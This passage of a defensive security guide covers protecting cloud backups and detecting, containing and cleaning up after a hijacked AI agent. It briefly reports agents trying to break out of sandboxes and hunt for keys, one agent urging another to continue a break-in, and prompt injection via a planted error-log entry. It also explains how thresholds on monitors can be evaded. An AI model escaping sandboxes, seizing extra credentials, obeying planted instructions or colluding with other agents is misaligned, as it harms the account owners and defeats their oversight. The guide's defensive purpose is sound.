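Nobody can change or delete a locked backup for a fixed period. On Azure, the owner sets a retention period and then locks it, after which no one can remove or shorten it. Before then, an attacker with the right permissions can delete the setting. Azure also has "resource locks", which block deletion even by the account's owner, but someone with permission to manage these locks can remove them first.

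The retention period should be longer than the time an attack is likely to go unnoticed. If the shop keeps each nightly backup for 14 days and an agent has been corrupting records for 21 days, every remaining backup contains corrupted records. Longer retention costs more and prevents the shop from erasing a customer's data from its backups on request.

### What the agent's credentials must not reach

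Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (August 2025) describes a criminal group that steals a victim's data, then uses the cloud's own functions to destroy the original and its backups. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the group deleted snapshots and backup containers and tried to remove the protections on the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure* reports that some data survived because of locked retention. The group turned to encrypting that data, using keys it had created in the victim's account and later deleted.

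These accounts don't mention an AI agent, but a hijacked agent with the same permissions could send the same requests. A backup therefore protects the shop only if the agent's credentials can't do any of the following:

- **Delete the backup.** A role that covers the whole storage service may include the backups without anyone having intended it.
- **Change its retention.** An agent could shorten the period from 30 days to one, and the storage service would then delete the older backups on schedule.
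- **Disable its encryption key.** The backup would still exist, but nobody could read it. One request could make every backup that uses the key useless.

A deleted key may be recoverable for a limited time. Tenable advises owners to revoke the attacker's access before restoring the key, presumably because the attacker could otherwise delete it again.

The simplest arrangement is to keep the backups and their key in a separate account that the agent's role can't enter. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS security specialists recommend something similar in their 2026 guidance. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they want companies to keep unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach.

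NHIMG's *How should security teams reduce ransomware risk in Amazon S3 recovery paths?* adds that only a few identities should be able to restore backups. An agent with that right could overwrite good records with old ones. NHIMG also recommends testing recovery. An agent that can edit the backup script could make it save empty files, which the lock would then preserve, and a recovery test can reveal this.

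### Trained models and their data

A company that trains its own AI models should back them up too, because the encryption program in JADEPUFFER's second campaign targets them. Clark's estimate, which is a security vendor's figure, is $75,000 to $500,000 per model, so losing five models on shared storage would cost a company $375,000 to $2.5 million.

Clark explains that a single training run is relatively cheap, and that most of the cost comes from repeated experiments and engineers' time. A company that still has its training settings and notes might therefore rebuild a model for much less, because it wouldn't have to repeat the failed experiments.

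Restoring a model from a backup also loses any training done since the backup, which Clark says can amount to weeks or months. The training data should have its own locked backup, because a company can rebuild a model from its data but generally can't recover the data from the model. The same is true of the indexes that AI applications search and the data those indexes are built from.

### Why a hijack looks like ordinary work

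Backups are more useful if the owner notices the attack while clean copies still exist, but the cloud's activity log may not help much in detecting it. AWS's security blog explains that on AgentCore, for example, one role covers every operation an agent performs unless the developer has the agent request narrower credentials for particular jobs. If the shop's repair agent deletes an old log file at 14:00 for an engineer and a customer record at 14:05 for an attacker, the log shows the same role making two permitted deletions.

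Network records have a similar limit. ARMO, a security vendor, notes that AWS's network traffic logs show that a connection took place but can't link it to a particular prompt or tool call.

In Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*, Rittenhouse compares an agent to an insider threat, an employee who might misuse valid access. He argues that defenders therefore have to watch how agents behave. The comparison is useful, but a hijacked agent might start acting against the company in the middle of one task and go back to normal for the next, which an employee rarely does.

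An investigator needs an agent's prompts, its tool calls and the results it read to find out why it did something. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that AWS's customers often lack these records when an incident begins, and nobody can collect them afterwards. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend sending them to storage where no one can alter them. That storage also needs protection, since it will contain any customer data or keys the agent has read.

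### Four signals of a hijack

**Unusual permission requests** include attempts to create users, take on unfamiliar roles or repeat an action the cloud interface has refused. They are easier to spot when the agent has narrow permissions, but they don't prove that an outsider is involved. AWS engineer Eric Brandwine told Computertrends that defensive agents given an impossible task start trying absurd things, such as breaking out of sandboxes and looking for more keys. The owner should stop an agent that does this, whether or not there is an attacker.

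**Access outside the task** is harder to define because the task changes. Defenders usually record an agent's normal activity and look for departures from it. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of this activity before adjusting the alarms, starting with the riskiest agents. Those agents are already running during that time and can be attacked before the alarms are adjusted. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that half of AWS's new AI decoys received their first attack within 107 minutes. These attacks show how quickly strangers start probing a new system, though they were not attempts to hijack agents.

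AWS's *Agentic security* recommends updating records of normal behaviour as agents change. This should reduce false alarms when an agent gets a new job, but it could also help a patient attacker, whose actions might gradually be recorded as normal.

**Decoy credentials** are keys that no legitimate job needs, so any attempt to use one is suspicious. *Decoy MCP server honeypot* combines a fake server of agent tools with a fake AWS key. Contacting the server triggers one alert, and trying the key triggers another. This method works from the first day because it doesn't need a record of normal behaviour. A legitimate agent might still trigger an alert if its own key fails and it looks for one that works.

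**Mass changes to data** can reveal encryption or deletion in progress. Clark recommends watching for many renamed files in folders that hold models. Counting changes is safer than looking for a particular file extension, which an attacker can easily change. But if the alarm sounds at 100 deletions a minute, an attacker who keeps to 99 can delete 142,560 files in a day without triggering it. One request may also be enough to delete an entire database.

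### Detection rates and product claims

Microsoft's filter flagged one of 32 attacks in Shah's LogJack tests, and Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's approval study. These tools check text or commands before anything runs, so neither result measures how often a monitor would recognise a hijacked agent from its activity in a cloud account.

AWS's evidence on detection consists of product claims. Help Net Security's *AWS retools Security Hub for AI and multicloud threats* (2026) describes additions to GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, that are meant to detect unusual use of AI models, the use of stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense, and attempted prompt injection. The first two might have alerted METR to its stolen key if the key had been for a service that GuardDuty monitors. Neither the article nor AWS's summary of its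 guidance with SANS gives a detection or false-alarm rate.

The false-alarm rate matters because hijacks are likely to be a tiny share of what agents do. If the shop's 30 agents make 100,000 legitimate requests a day and a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, the shop gets 100 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 25 hours of work a day. The staff would soon stop looking carefully, so even a detector that catches 99% of hijacks could be useless.

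### Cutting off access on four layers

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend containing an agent on four layers at the same time, because an attacker could use any layer that was still open.

| What the owner does | What could continue if the owner skipped it |
|---|---|
| Revoke credentials and suspend sessions | The attacker uses copied credentials from another computer |
| Block outbound traffic | The agent sends out data it has already collected |
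| Disable tools and freeze the agent's state | The agent keeps running commands on its own machine, or evidence of what it was doing disappears |
| Restrict access to data and increase logging | Another compromised identity reaches the same data, with little record of it |

Revoking credentials has to include the means of getting new ones, or the agent's machine can simply collect another set from the metadata service.

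The guidance also recommends "circuit breakers", automatic rules that suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. The reason given is that an agent won't stop to reconsider after a warning as a person would. This is slightly too strong, since one of OpenAI's agents did pause during the Hugging Face break-in. But another agent then urged it to continue, so an owner still can't rely on an agent to stop itself.

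Saul, who leads the AWS team that helps customers respond to attacks, warns that stopping an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it. The shop's agent, for example, might be halfway through changing the order service's settings. He also warns that a badly planned response may do more harm than the attacker, and recommends deciding in advance what can be shut off, how that would harm the business and who has the authority to accept that harm.

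### A ten-minute intrusion and a fifteen-minute review

The time at which a response takes effect is the sum of three delays:

time of cut-off = time until the alert + time for review + time to apply the cut-off

Suppose an attacker hijacks the shop's agent at minute 0 and copies its credentials at minute 3. The attacker uses them to take on a second role at minute 6 and creates a new administrator at minute 10. This is about as fast as the AWS intrusion that Sysdig reconstructed. An alert arrives at minute 4, when the attacker tries a decoy key, and a cut-off takes one minute to apply.

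| Response | When the agent's credentials stop working | What the attacker has gained |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the alert for 15 minutes, then cuts off access | Minute 20 | An administrator's account, for ten minutes so far |
| Software cuts off access, then a person reviews the alert | Minute 5 | Credentials that no longer work |
| Software stops only the agent's process | When they expire | An administrator's account from minute 10 |

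Applying the cut-off takes a minute, so with the 15-minute review it would take effect at minute 16 even if the alert came at minute 0. That would be too late, because the attacker would already have their own account and revoking the agent's credentials would not remove it. The automatic cut-off has to take effect before minute 6, when the attacker would get a second role's credentials, which would keep working after the shop revoked the agent's own. The alert must therefore arrive before minute 5.

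A person can still review the automatic decision and reverse it. If the shop's software wrongly suspends the repair agent four times a week and each review takes 15 minutes, the shop loses an hour of the agent's work. That is acceptable to protect the whole account, provided the shop has made sure a half-finished repair won't break anything. A hundred false alarms a day would be unworkable. Automatic cut-offs are therefore best reserved for signals with few innocent explanations, such as the use of a decoy key.

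AWS likewise recommends containing some behaviour immediately and leaving other decisions to people, and it has built a similar division into a preview feature of Continuum, its automated security service. Clubic's *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes* reports that Continuum can isolate resources and quarantine credentials during an attack, and gives staff instructions when a person has to approve a step. These are also product claims, with no published measurements of how often Continuum cuts off the wrong thing.

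### What remains after the agent stops

Stopping the agent's process ends its current work, but the attacker may have prepared other ways back in. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* reports that in the intrusion Sysdig reconstructed, the attacker created new keys for existing users. The attacker also started a publicly accessible server that gave access without AWS credentials, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. Revoking every key would not have removed that access. The agent that attacked AWS's decoy set up scheduled tasks, which can keep running after the program that created them has stopped. The owner has to search the logs for everything the hijacked identity created and remove it.

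An instruction planted in the agent's memory also survives a restart and new credentials. AWS's security blog explains that AgentCore automatically adds stored memories to later conversations. The owner can restore a copy of the memory from before the hijack or, if nobody knows when the hijack began, start with an empty one. An empty memory is safer, but the agent loses anything useful it had learned.

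The text that caused the hijack may also still be where the attacker put it. If the shop restores its data, replaces the credentials and clears the memory but leaves the malformed order in the error log, the restarted agent could read the entry and obey it again. Before restarting the agent, the shop should save a copy of the entry as evidence, remove it from the log, and find out how it got there so that it can stop the attacker from sending another.
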